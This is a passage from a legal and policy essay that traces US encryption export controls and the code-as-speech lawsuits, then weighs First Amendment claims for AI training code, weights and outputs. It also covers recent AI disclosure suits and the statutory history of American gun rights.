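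The Commerce Department lifted most of these limits in January 2000. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length to all but a few embargoed countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three lawsuits challenged the controls while the government was revising them. Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in the back. Officials said he could, but when he then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, they classified the disk as a munition.

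A federal district judge ruled against Karn in 1996. The judge assumed that the First Amendment covered the code but found that the government restricted it for what it could do on a computer, not for any idea it expressed. The judge therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the rule. An appeals court sent the case back after oversight of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, and it never decided the speech question.

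In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent the State Department the source code for an encryption program called Snuffle and papers explaining it, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Officials told him he needed a licence to publish. He sued, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority found that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

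The Bernstein majority's reasoning was fairly narrow. It relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and check one another's work, as Krause (2026) explains in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a later appeals court opinion. The majority took no position on object code. One of its two judges added that source code also controls computers, and that the First Amendment doesn't protect that function.

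The panel also held that the controls on other encryption products could not be separated from those on source code, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999). If the decision had stood, a case about a student's right to publish Snuffle could also have ended the controls on commercial encryption software.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* before a larger panel and withdrew its earlier opinion (Hug, 1999). The court later moved the argument to March 2000 at the government's request, according to case files kept by the digital rights group EFF. By then new export rules had made much of the dispute moot, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers can still quote the withdrawn opinion for its reasoning, but it binds no court. Earlier rulings for Bernstein by a district judge survive,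 though they don't bind other judges either.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption code on the website for his course on computers and the law, according to *Constitutional Law* (2001), a note in the Harvard Law Review. The ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* recounts that he also worried the export rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students to the class. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled software.

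In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The court said intermediate scrutiny should apply, and sent Junger's case back without deciding whether the old or new export rules met that standard. The ruling remains binding in those four states, which makes it a stronger precedent than Bernstein.

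### Expression and function

Source code can teach a student how a cipher works, and the student can also run it on a computer to encrypt messages. Karn, Bernstein and Junger emphasised its use in teaching, while the government focused on what it could do when run. Both descriptions were accurate, so the courts had to decide how much weight to give each.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, gave the clearest answer in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Unlike the code in earlier cases, which provided encryption, the disputed program, DeCSS, unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, had posted it, and film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans distributing tools for getting around copy protection.

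The court agreed that Corley's code, whether source code or object code, was speech when one programmer shared it with another, but held that a programmer's instructions to a computer were not. The copyright law applied to DeCSS because the program could unlock discs, whether or not anyone read its code. The court therefore used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban. Corley could still write about DeCSS and criticise the law, but he could not post the program or knowingly link to it.

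Courts that treat code as speech have thus held governments to a moderately demanding test, and governments have passed it. On the broad reading, a right-to-compute law like Montana's would go further, because a plaintiff wouldn't have to show that a program expresses anything and the government would have to meet a test close to strict scrutiny. Corley might have had a better chance under that test, because a milder law could have punished people who copied films illegally without restricting the program.

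### Why the government gave way

The lawsuits put pressure on the government. The Bernstein panel's ruling threatened the entire system of encryption controls, and four months later, in September 1999, the White House announced its plan to relax them. The new exception for publicly available source code gave Bernstein and Junger much of what they had asked for and helped the government avoid a final defeat in court.

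But the controls had started to loosen before any appeals court ruled against them, and the government had won the Karn case. The 2000 rules also freed ordinary commercial products, whose makers had a much weaker claim to be engaged in speech than a professor with a course website. Companies wanted to sell one strong version of their software everywhere, and by 1999 more than half the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to relax the controls.

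Foreign competition strengthened the companies' case. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. A German bank that couldn't buy strong American software could buy a foreign product instead, so the controls cost American companies sales without reliably keeping encryption from foreigners.

Evidence also grew that the limits were technically futile. PGP had already spread around the world, and people could legally export its source code as a printed book and scan it abroad. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000, which showed that the government's compromise on key length gave businesses poor security.

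Futility alone doesn't explain why the export controls ended when they did, because people could get around them from the start and they still lasted for years. The controls also had an effect. Determined users could find PGP, but most people use whatever comes with their software, and the export rules kept weak encryption in widely used products throughout the 1990s. Some of it remained in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using old export-grade keys.

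Business pressure and foreign competition were probably the main causes. They explain why the government freed commercial products and why it did so while internet commerce was growing quickly. The lawsuits probably did more to shape the exception for published source code and to make further delay risky.

### Printable guns

People made the arguments about encryption again in a dispute over guns. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for making the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, with a 3D printer. The State Department ordered the company to take them down. Officials treated posting the files as an export because files on the internet can cross borders, according to Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules*. Investigators had used the same theory against Zimmermann.

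The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the order while the case continued. The majority held that the risk to national security outweighed the company's interest in temporary relief, and it did not decide the speech question. Popular Science's headline overstates that decision. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) notes that the government settled in 2018, before any court had resolved the question. In 2020 the federal government moved control of many such files to the Commerce Department, much as it had done with encryption. Posting files that are ready to feed into a printer can still require a licence.

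In November 2018, New Jersey had meanwhile made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing guns to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law under the First and Second Amendments. The Second Amendment claim failed because the plaintiffs had not alleged that any of them had tried to print a gun and been prevented. The court therefore did not decide whether people have a right to print guns.

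The Third Circuit, whose territory includes New Jersey, ruled against them on the speech claim in February 2026. In the unanimous opinion, Judge Krause held that the First Amendment can cover code but that courts cannot assume it does. A challenger must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Judges should consider the type of code, its purpose, how people use it, what it communicates, and who is communicating with whom. Code with no expressive purpose or use gets no First Amendment protection.

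Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music. Playing or composing music is always expressive, she wrote, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. Nor is an act protected speech merely because people can learn from it, since robbing a bank could teach someone how to rob banks. If all code automatically counted as protected speech, a law against distributing ransomware would be suspect.

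The decision leaves open whether some gun files are speech. Defense Distributed had listed many kinds of file, including plain text about gun laws that New Jersey's statute doesn't restrict, without explaining which files the law covered or what they communicated. The company declined the trial judge's offer to let it add these details. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code.

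In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026), who represent the plaintiffs, ask the US Supreme Court to adopt the Sixth Circuit's approach instead of the Third Circuit's. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, code that communicates is speech, and a judge considers its function only when deciding whether the restriction is justified. They point out that incitement and threats also have practical effects, yet courts treat them as speech before asking whether the government may punish them. They also warn that the Third Circuit's test could require expert technical detail at the start of a case. A federal court in Florida adopted that test about two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling.

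The order of these steps determines who has to produce evidence first. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the government would have to justify restricting a printable gun file even if most people only use it to make guns, whereas under the Third Circuit's approach, the case can end before the government has to justify anything. But a programmer with a genuine expressive purpose should usually be able to describe it, as Bernstein did, so the new test is less of an obstacle than the petition suggests.

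New Jersey initially declined to answer the petition, but the justices requested a response in September, and the state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The Court had not decided by early December whether to hear the case. A request for a response suggests that at least one justice was interested, though the Court turns down most such petitions. It could take the case only to settle a separate dispute about whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas.

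### How far the comparison with AI goes

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a criminal's messages, but it can't break into a hospital's network or help design a pathogen. As more people adopted it, online banking and shopping became safer, so the government could remove most controls and expect large security benefits along with the harms. AI models can help defenders too, but they can directly help attackers. The good results of loosening controls on encryption are therefore weak evidence that unrestricted access to AI would have equally good results.

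Some AI models resemble PGP more closely in how they can be copied. PGP was a small program that ran on a home computer, and officials had no practical way to recall it after its release. Open-weight models also spread as files, although the largest need expensive hardware to run. A government that tried to withdraw popular weights after publication would face much the same problem as Zimmermann's investigators.

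Training a frontier model requires thousands of scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and usually a large data centre, none of which can be scanned from a book as encryption code was. Officials can identify the few companies able to train one and inspect or license them before the model exists. The argument that control is futile is therefore much stronger against a ban on copying published weights than against a rule for frontier training.

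The legal comparison between encryption software and AI models is also incomplete, because Junger's source code was text that a programmer could read and discuss, whereas model weights are billions of numbers that people mostly use by running them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not their weights, though no court has settled the question.

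State right-to-compute laws could not have helped the encryption campaigners, because the controls were federal. AI companies have also been less united than the software industry was in the 1990s. Microsoft, for example, endorsed AI licensing in 2023.

The federal government never completely gave up control of encryption. Exporters still need licences for embargoed countries and for some sales to foreign governments. They must also submit certain products for government review before export and report others every year.

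## Free-speech claims for AI models

Montana's Right to Compute Act does not help an AI company challenge a federal licensing law or a California safety law. The First Amendment might, because it binds Congress, federal agencies and every state and local government. It is also much harder to change than a statute, because an amendment takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The main federal civil rights statute lets people and companies sue state officials for violating the First Amendment and usually recover legal fees if they win.

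If courts held that building and releasing AI models is fully protected speech, the country would have something close to a national right to compute. Much depends on whether the government restricts writing training code, publishing the finished weights, or selling access to the model's output. Users also have their own right to receive information.

### Writing and running training code

Training code has a good claim to be speech. Engineers write it, usually in Python, and other engineers read it and improve on it. Mark and Scher note that graduate courses teach many of the techniques it uses. Publishing a new training algorithm is much like what Daniel Bernstein did with his encryption program, and the court that ruled for Peter Junger would probably treat the algorithm as speech.

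The free-speech claim is weaker for a company that keeps its code secret, because the company isn't telling the public anything. It is weaker still for running the code. A compute threshold limits only what engineers do with a data centre, and they can still publish, teach and argue about their methods. Villasenor's distinction in Scientific American between writing software and running it also applies here, and supporters of a cap on computation could say that the cap affects artists only incidentally.

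Developers can reply that government may not suppress speech by restricting what people need to produce it. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though the tax did not depend on what they printed. The Court accepted that newspapers must pay the same taxes as other businesses. A cap on all very large training runs would cover models that design proteins as well as models that generate text, so it looks more like a general business rule. But the Court also objected that an exemption left only a few large papers paying the tax, and a compute threshold would likewise apply to only a few companies.

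### Publishing weights

Mark and Scher doubt that model weights are speech, since nobody discusses individual weights and they serve as instructions for a machine rather than information for a reader. They compare an AI model to a skyscraper. Architects and engineers use its plans to share ideas, but the government can still regulate the building's lift shafts and fire exits.

They acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. A language model, unlike a fire exit, is built to produce language, so its function is harder to separate from expression. In an April 2026 lawsuit against Colorado, Elon Musk's company xAI argued that an AI model is itself a form of expression (LexisNexis, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, supports that view by citing *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay group's contingent. The Court held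 that speakers keep their free-speech rights even when they combine many voices without a single clear message. On this argument, a developer who selects and blends training data resembles a parade organiser.

Cato's argument is really about a model's output, because people see the output, as spectators see a parade, but hardly anyone reads the weights. Publishers of open-weight models could make a better argument, that researchers download weights to study how models work and then publish what they find. The Third Circuit wanted Defense Distributed to describe that sort of expressive use in the dispute over printable guns. The argument might persuade a judge that some releases are speech, but most people download a model to run it, and a rule aimed at what the model can do would still probably get only intermediate scrutiny.

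### What a model produces

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher. The publisher doesn't write every article, but it hires the reporters and sets their procedures. An AI company similarly chooses the training data and uses human feedback to encourage some answers and discourage others. *AI + 1A* (2026), Barthold's paper for the think tank TechFreedom, relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' curation of their main feeds as expression. Barthold considers an AI company's choices about data and guardrails no less expressive than an editor's.

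One objection to treating a model's output as the company's speech is that nobody at the company has written, or even seen, most of it. The law professor Larry Lessig argues that words originated by an algorithm aren't the programmer's speech if no person programmed their substance in advance. Another professor, Dan Burk, compares AI text to patterns in clouds, which people find meaningful although nobody meant anything by them. Volokh and colleagues answer that developers set out to produce text that people will understand. But they admit that comparing developers to publishers "may prove too much", because almost any business decision affects what a company publishes.

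Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a separate opinion in *Moody*. She contrasted engineers who write an algorithm to carry out their company's policy on hateful posts with owners who ask an AI tool to decide what is hateful and remove it. She questioned whether a human makes an expressive choice when the tool decides. The Court didn't need to answer that question to decide the case, and her opinion binds no court.

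A federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, drew on Barrett's opinion in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's teenage son had killed himself after talking to a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*, and she sued the company behind it. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 she refused, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so the case ended without a definitive answer, as Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*

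In *Garcia*, Conway declined to decide whether AI output is speech before seeing evidence, though people sometimes wrongly describe the case as a ruling that it isn't. Barthold still objects to her approach, arguing that the law has never required human choice in each output and that judges couldn't apply such a test consistently. The second point is reasonable, because human contributions to AI text range from a one-word prompt to a careful edit.

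The publisher comparison fits some outputs much better than others. A company that trains a model to defend a political philosophy is using it to spread ideas. But if the same model produces instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, even though the company tried to train it not to, the company can hardly call those instructions its editorial message. A developer's own speech claim is therefore often weakest for the outputs that most worry safety regulators.

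### The user's right to receive information

Volokh and colleagues think users have the strongest free-speech claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the American reader's rights, regardless of whether the foreign sender had any. Volokh and colleagues reason that if Americans may read a foreign government's magazine, they may also read text from a machine. They add that people use AI to write things of their own, much as they use cameras to record the police, and several appeals courts have protected such recording.

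Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to extend this argument to rules that apply only to companies. Los Angeles had punished a bookseller for stocking an obscene book, whether or not he knew what was in it. The Court objected that booksellers would respond by stocking only books they had inspected, leaving the public with less to read. A vague duty to prevent harmful answers could similarly lead AI companies to make their models refuse to answer lawful questions.

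The legal scholars Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik reject most protection for AI output and argue that the right to listen covers only communications made by humans. They also warn that treating output as speech could prevent courts from treating AI as a product and holding companies liable for the harm it does. Mark and Scher are sceptical for a different reason, writing that the crash of a falling tree isn't speech just because someone hears it. But they expect courts to protect text that a person creates with an AI model, because the person intends to express something.

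Volokh and colleagues have the stronger argument when the government is censoring ideas. If a state barred chatbots from criticising its climate policy, readers would lose that criticism regardless of who or what wrote it. The fear about liability is somewhat exaggerated, since speakers can already be liable for fraud and defamation. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) shares some of the sceptics' worries but concludes that current doctrine protects AI-generated content, including much that is harmful. Mei thinks the doctrine needs rebuilding because it is becoming a "generalized veto on governance".

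The right to receive information is a much weaker basis for challenging a limit on training, because a limit on future models does not take away anything people can already read. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel to Cuba even though they stopped an American from learning about the country first-hand. The right also does not cover what an AI agent does on its user's behalf, such as breaking into a company's network.

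### How a court chooses the level of review

A court that finds that a law restricts speech must still decide how strictly to review it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein applies to AI the usual distinction between restrictions based on viewpoint, restrictions based on subject, and content-neutral restrictions. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law that forbids chatbots to criticise vaccines, because it restricts a viewpoint. A law that forbids them to discuss vaccines at all restricts a subject and would ordinarily get strict scrutiny. A limit on computing power is content-neutral, like a city's limit on the volume of outdoor music, and would get intermediate scrutiny at most.

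Safety rules can contain both content-neutral and content-based parts. Mark and Scher argue that testing a model for scheming or power-seeking targets conduct. A requirement that the model refuse to give instructions for biological weapons depends on what the text is about, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. Developers could also argue that safety training has side effects on a model's political answers. A legislature could limit its risk of losing in court by writing these requirements as separate provisions, so that a judge can strike down one without the others.

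### Licences and secret research

Mark and Scher test two policies in detail. Under "approval regulation", a developer would need government permission to train a model, publish its weights or offer access to it. Under research classification, officials could declare dangerous AI research secret and punish people who published it, as the Atomic Energy Act allows for nuclear weapons research.

Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend. An order not to publish is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. Mark and Scher used a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under that test, the government must show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. In 1979 a federal judge did block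 the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. The destructive power of hydrogen bombs was well known, but Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that officials had comparable evidence about AI.

They are more optimistic about licensing, which they call an administrative prior restraint. If a licence restricts speech because of its content, the law needs clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify any refusal. That last requirement is a bigger problem than they suggest, because they want developers to show that a model is safe before release, as drug companies do with drugs. Officials would instead have to show why the model is dangerous, which may be hard without relying on the developer's own tests.

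A content-neutral scheme could avoid this. Mark and Scher say that such a scheme needs no procedural safeguards, which goes slightly too far. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the case they cite, the Supreme Court still expected permit rules to have adequate standards and effective court review. A scheme that let a regulator refuse any model that seemed "unsafe" would be vulnerable to challenge. Even with a well-drafted scheme, the government would have to show an important interest, but courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important, so preventing a biological attack would surely qualify.

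For content-based rules, Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that the government can have a compelling interest in preventing future harm from AI. That is probably right, but the groups in *Holder* had a record of violence, and the Court stressed that people could still speak about them independently. A company that publishes weights for everyone isn't helping any particular group, so its lawyers would have good reason to argue that *Holder* doesn't apply.

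### Disclosure laws and xAI's suit in California

Most AI safety laws so far require companies to publish information rather than ask for permission. That raises a separate First Amendment problem, because a government that makes a company publish something is compelling it to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts may use:

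- Strict scrutiny is the starting point when government dictates what someone must say.
- The *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, applies to commercial speech. The disclosure must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. The required statement must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome.

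The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has applied the lenient test less readily in recent years. In 2019 it upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. It later blocked California laws that made social media companies report how they handled topics such as hate speech, and made online services assess their risks to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold see a rough pattern in which judges are more comfortable with laws that make a company explain how its product works than with laws that make it describe the product as harmful.

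California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing that it compelled speech, took xAI's trade secrets and was too vague. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models. He applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court has applied only to misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to tell whether California had demanded more than it needed, and wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

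xAI appealed and, on November 18, asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in force. The company, now called SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, sides with California and argues in its brief, described on the page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), for relaxed review of laws that give people accurate information about products.

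Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could also threaten the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined a brief supporting California, thought the company's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". Even if that is true of this appeal, the safety laws could be harder to defend than AB 2013, because assessing catastrophic risk involves judgement, not just reporting facts such as the source of a dataset. Companies could say the state is forcing them to give an opinion on a disputed subject.

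In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked mandatory reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The blocked risk reports look more like an AI company's safety assessment than a list of datasets does. A frontier safety law would be easier to defend if it required companies to report which tests they had run and the results.

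### The suits in Colorado and Minnesota

xAI's lawsuit against Colorado challenged a law on algorithmic discrimination. The US Justice Department joined in about two weeks later with a separate argument, that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. By July, Colorado had repealed the law, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counts the case as the first win for the department's AI Litigation Task Force. The repeal leaves little reason for a judge to decide whether an AI model is expression, so the win gives other developers no precedent on that question.

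In July, xAI also sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude ones. The ban took effect on August 1, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the ban restricts speech based on its content and is too broad, and the Justice Department again supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

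A federal judge refused to block the ban on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed before suing. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, and that the company appealed the same day. The content-based argument is serious, because the ban depends on what an image shows. But Minnesota has an unusually strong interest in protecting the people in the pictures, who never agreed to appear in them. A ruling on nude images might also have little bearing on a rule for training frontier models.

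## How gun rights were built by statute, organisation and court ruling

American gun owners got most of their legal protections from legislatures, whereas a developer who claims free-speech protection for an AI model needs a judge to agree. Most of these gun protections predate 2008, when the Supreme Court first recognised an individual right to own a gun. In *Securing Gun Rights by Statute* (2022), the law professor Jacob Charles catalogues these laws and argues that state bans on local gun rules alone probably prevent more regulation than the Second Amendment does.

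The Second Amendment refers to the right of the people "to keep and bear Arms", but it opens with a clause about "a well regulated Militia". For most of the twentieth century, judges tied the right to militia service. No federal appeals court held otherwise until 2001.

### Stopping cities from making gun rules

In 1981 the village of Morton Grove, outside Chicago, banned handguns. A federal appeals court upheld the ban the next year, holding that the Second Amendment did not bind state or local governments. The National Rifle Association (NRA) had previously supported local control, but it feared that other towns would copy Morton Grove. It asked state legislatures to take away local governments' power to regulate guns, and over the next 25 years almost every state did so at least in part.

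Texas has a typical law, which bars local governments from regulating the ownership, carrying, storage, sale, licensing or registration of guns. States traditionally overrode local rules to replace them with a uniform state rule, but many of these laws remove local rules without replacing them.

About half a dozen states also threaten local officials with fines, lawsuits or removal from office for passing or enforcing gun rules. In 2012 Kentucky made it a crime for officials to do this, and it also lets people sue over a local rule and recover their legal fees.

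Pennsylvania's law covers the ownership, possession, transfer and transport of guns, so in 2019 Pittsburgh's city council tried to get around it by banning the "use" of assault weapons in public places. A trial court struck the ban down because the state had meant to control the whole subject. The same year, the city council in Des Moines, Iowa, dropped a plan to restrict high-capacity magazines, partly because it expected to lose under state law.

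Charles concedes that nobody can count the rules that officials never proposed, so the claim that these laws block more than the Second Amendment does is a judgement. It is plausible, because judges upheld most of the gun laws challenged in the years after 2008. Preemption also has a reasonable defence, which is that someone driving across a state with a gun in the car can't be expected to learn a new rule in every town. This is a good argument for uniform rules on transporting guns, but a weak one for stopping a city from banning guns in its own offices.

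### Carrying a gun without a permit

In 1987, 16 states generally banned people from carrying concealed guns, and 26 let officials decide whether an applicant had a good enough reason. Only one state required no permit. Florida changed its law that year to require officials to issue a permit to anyone who met fixed conditions, such as training and a background check. Other states copied Florida, and many later dropped the permit requirement. Alaska did so in 2003 and Montana in 2021, according to USCCA's *constitutional carry*, a list kept by a gun owners' association. Louisiana became the 29th state without a permit requirement in 2024. About 47 per cent of Americans now live in such states, the NRA magazine Shooting Illustrated reports in *Carry Permit Numbers Decline with Increase in Constitutional Carry*.

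Dropping the permit also drops the training and background check that came with it, although anyone who buys a gun from a licensed dealer still goes through a federal check. Supporters call these laws "constitutional carry", but judges at the time did not read the Constitution as requiring them. In its 2008 decision, the Supreme Court noted that most nineteenth-century courts had upheld bans on carrying concealed weapons.

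In 2022 the Court ruled that states may not require a special reason for carrying a gun. By then only New York, five other states and the District of Columbia still required one, as the Court recounts in a later case, *Wolford et al. v. Lopez, Attorney General of Hawaii* (2026). Legislatures, sometimes pushed by lower courts, had already changed the law everywhere else.

### Federal limits on records, research and lawsuits

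Congress banned a national gun registry in the Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986, so dealers keep the sales records themselves. When police recover a gun at a crime scene, federal agents have to contact the manufacturer and trace the sales down to the dealer, who looks up the first buyer. Later private sales often leave no record. Without a registry, the government can't easily check whether someone newly convicted of a felony still owns guns.

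The Act also narrowed the definition of a gun dealer, so that occasional sellers needed no licence. In 1993 Congress required licensed dealers to run background checks, but the requirement didn't cover those sellers. But the 1986 Act also restricted gun owners, by banning civilians from buying newly made machine guns.

The Dickey Amendment of 1996 barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, from spending injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The wording didn't forbid research, but Congress also cut $2.6 million from the agency's budget, the amount it had spent on firearm research the year before, and officials took the cut as a warning. The CDC largely stopped funding studies of gun violence, and Charles writes that the amendment discouraged other federal funding too. Congress clarified in 2018 that the agency could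 do such research, and set aside $25 million for it in the 2020 budget. In the meantime, legislators who wanted to know whether a gun law would save lives had much less evidence than they could have had.

In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against the gun industry over a criminal's misuse of a gun. More than 30 cities had sued gun companies, following the example of successful suits against tobacco companies. New York City, for instance, accused manufacturers and sellers of knowing that some of their guns would reach illegal markets and doing too little to prevent it. An appeals court used the Act to end New York's case in 2008.

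Most of the suits had been failing, but Congress worried that the cost of defending against them would bankrupt the companies. It had a similar worry about vaccine makers in 1986, when it limited lawsuits but set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. It created no such fund for victims of gun crime, who can still sue in a few situations, such as when a company knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on that exception and won a $73 million settlement in 2022 from the insurers of Remington, which made the rifle used in the shooting.

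### Gun rights against private owners

These laws mostly protected gun owners from government. Charles describes a second wave, from the early 2000s, in which legislatures also protected them from employers, universities and landlords. After an Oklahoma company fired a worker in 2002 for breaking its gun ban, the state legislature made it illegal for employers to ban guns kept in cars in company car parks. By 2020, 24 states had a similar law. At least ten required public colleges to allow some concealed guns on campus.

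Florida's 2005 "stand your ground" law removed the duty to retreat, when it was safe to do so, before using deadly force in a public place. By early 2020, 34 states had such a law or something similar. ALEC, the group behind the model Right to Compute Act, helped spread these laws.

The second wave went well beyond a negative right. The movement had begun by asking the government to leave people alone, but now it wanted the government to intervene on their behalf. A business that keeps guns off its land is also exercising a property right, and the car-park laws override that right. Supporters defended these laws as protecting a constitutional right, though the Second Amendment had never required them.

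### Members, voters and identity

The NRA was founded in 1871 to improve marksmanship. It had helped to weaken gun bills since the 1930s, but its leaders accepted some regulation, and in the 1970s they planned to focus more on hunting and outdoor sports. At the 1977 annual meeting in Cincinnati, members who opposed almost any gun control voted the leaders out. In 1980, the NRA endorsed a presidential candidate for the first time, backing Ronald Reagan.

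NRA membership grew from about one million in 1977 to roughly three million by the mid-1980s, and the organisation claimed about five million members in the late 2010s. Its membership and income have since fallen, following a scandal over its leaders' spending. States still kept dropping their permit requirements, so by then the movement no longer depended on one organisation.

The NRA's power came more from how much its supporters cared than from how many there were. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe compared decades of editorials in the NRA's magazine with letters to newspapers about guns. Both described gun owners as responsible, patriotic citizens whom politicians and the press looked down on. The NRA had encouraged people to see owning a gun as part of who they were, so a proposed gun law could feel like a personal attack. A committed gun owner may vote on guns alone, while someone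 who supports background checks may care more about taxes or schools when voting.

This difference helps to explain what happened to background checks in Congress:

- In 2013, a few months after the Sandy Hook shooting, polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported checks on all gun buyers. A Senate proposal to extend checks to sales at gun shows and online got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed.
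- In a 2019 survey that Charles cites, more than 75 per cent of gun owners themselves supported universal checks. The House of Representatives passed a bill for them that year and again in 2021, but the Senate never voted on either.
- In 2021 the Pew Research Center found 81 per cent support for checks on private sales. The law that Congress passed in 2022 added a search of juvenile records for buyers under 21 and required more sellers to get a licence, but it still left many private sales unchecked.

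Charles thinks existing gun-rights statutes explain much of the gap between policy and public opinion. They explain why a city with a large majority for gun control can't act, but not how Congress votes, since it can repeal its own statutes. In Congress, the intensity of the opposition and the Senate's 60-vote rule mattered more.

### What the Supreme Court added

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), a security officer named Dick Heller challenged a law that stopped nearly everyone in Washington from keeping a handgun at home. The Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four, holding that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to have arms for self-defence. Two years later, it ruled that state and local governments must also respect this right.

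The Court also listed rules it presumed lawful, including bans on gun possession by felons, bans on guns in schools, and conditions on commercial sales. *The Second Amendment*, by Lund and Winkler, explains that lower courts then upheld most gun laws, often because they found the law substantially related to an important government interest. The law professors Eric Ruben and Joseph Blocher counted more than a thousand Second Amendment challenges between *Heller* and early 2016, of which about 9 per cent succeeded.

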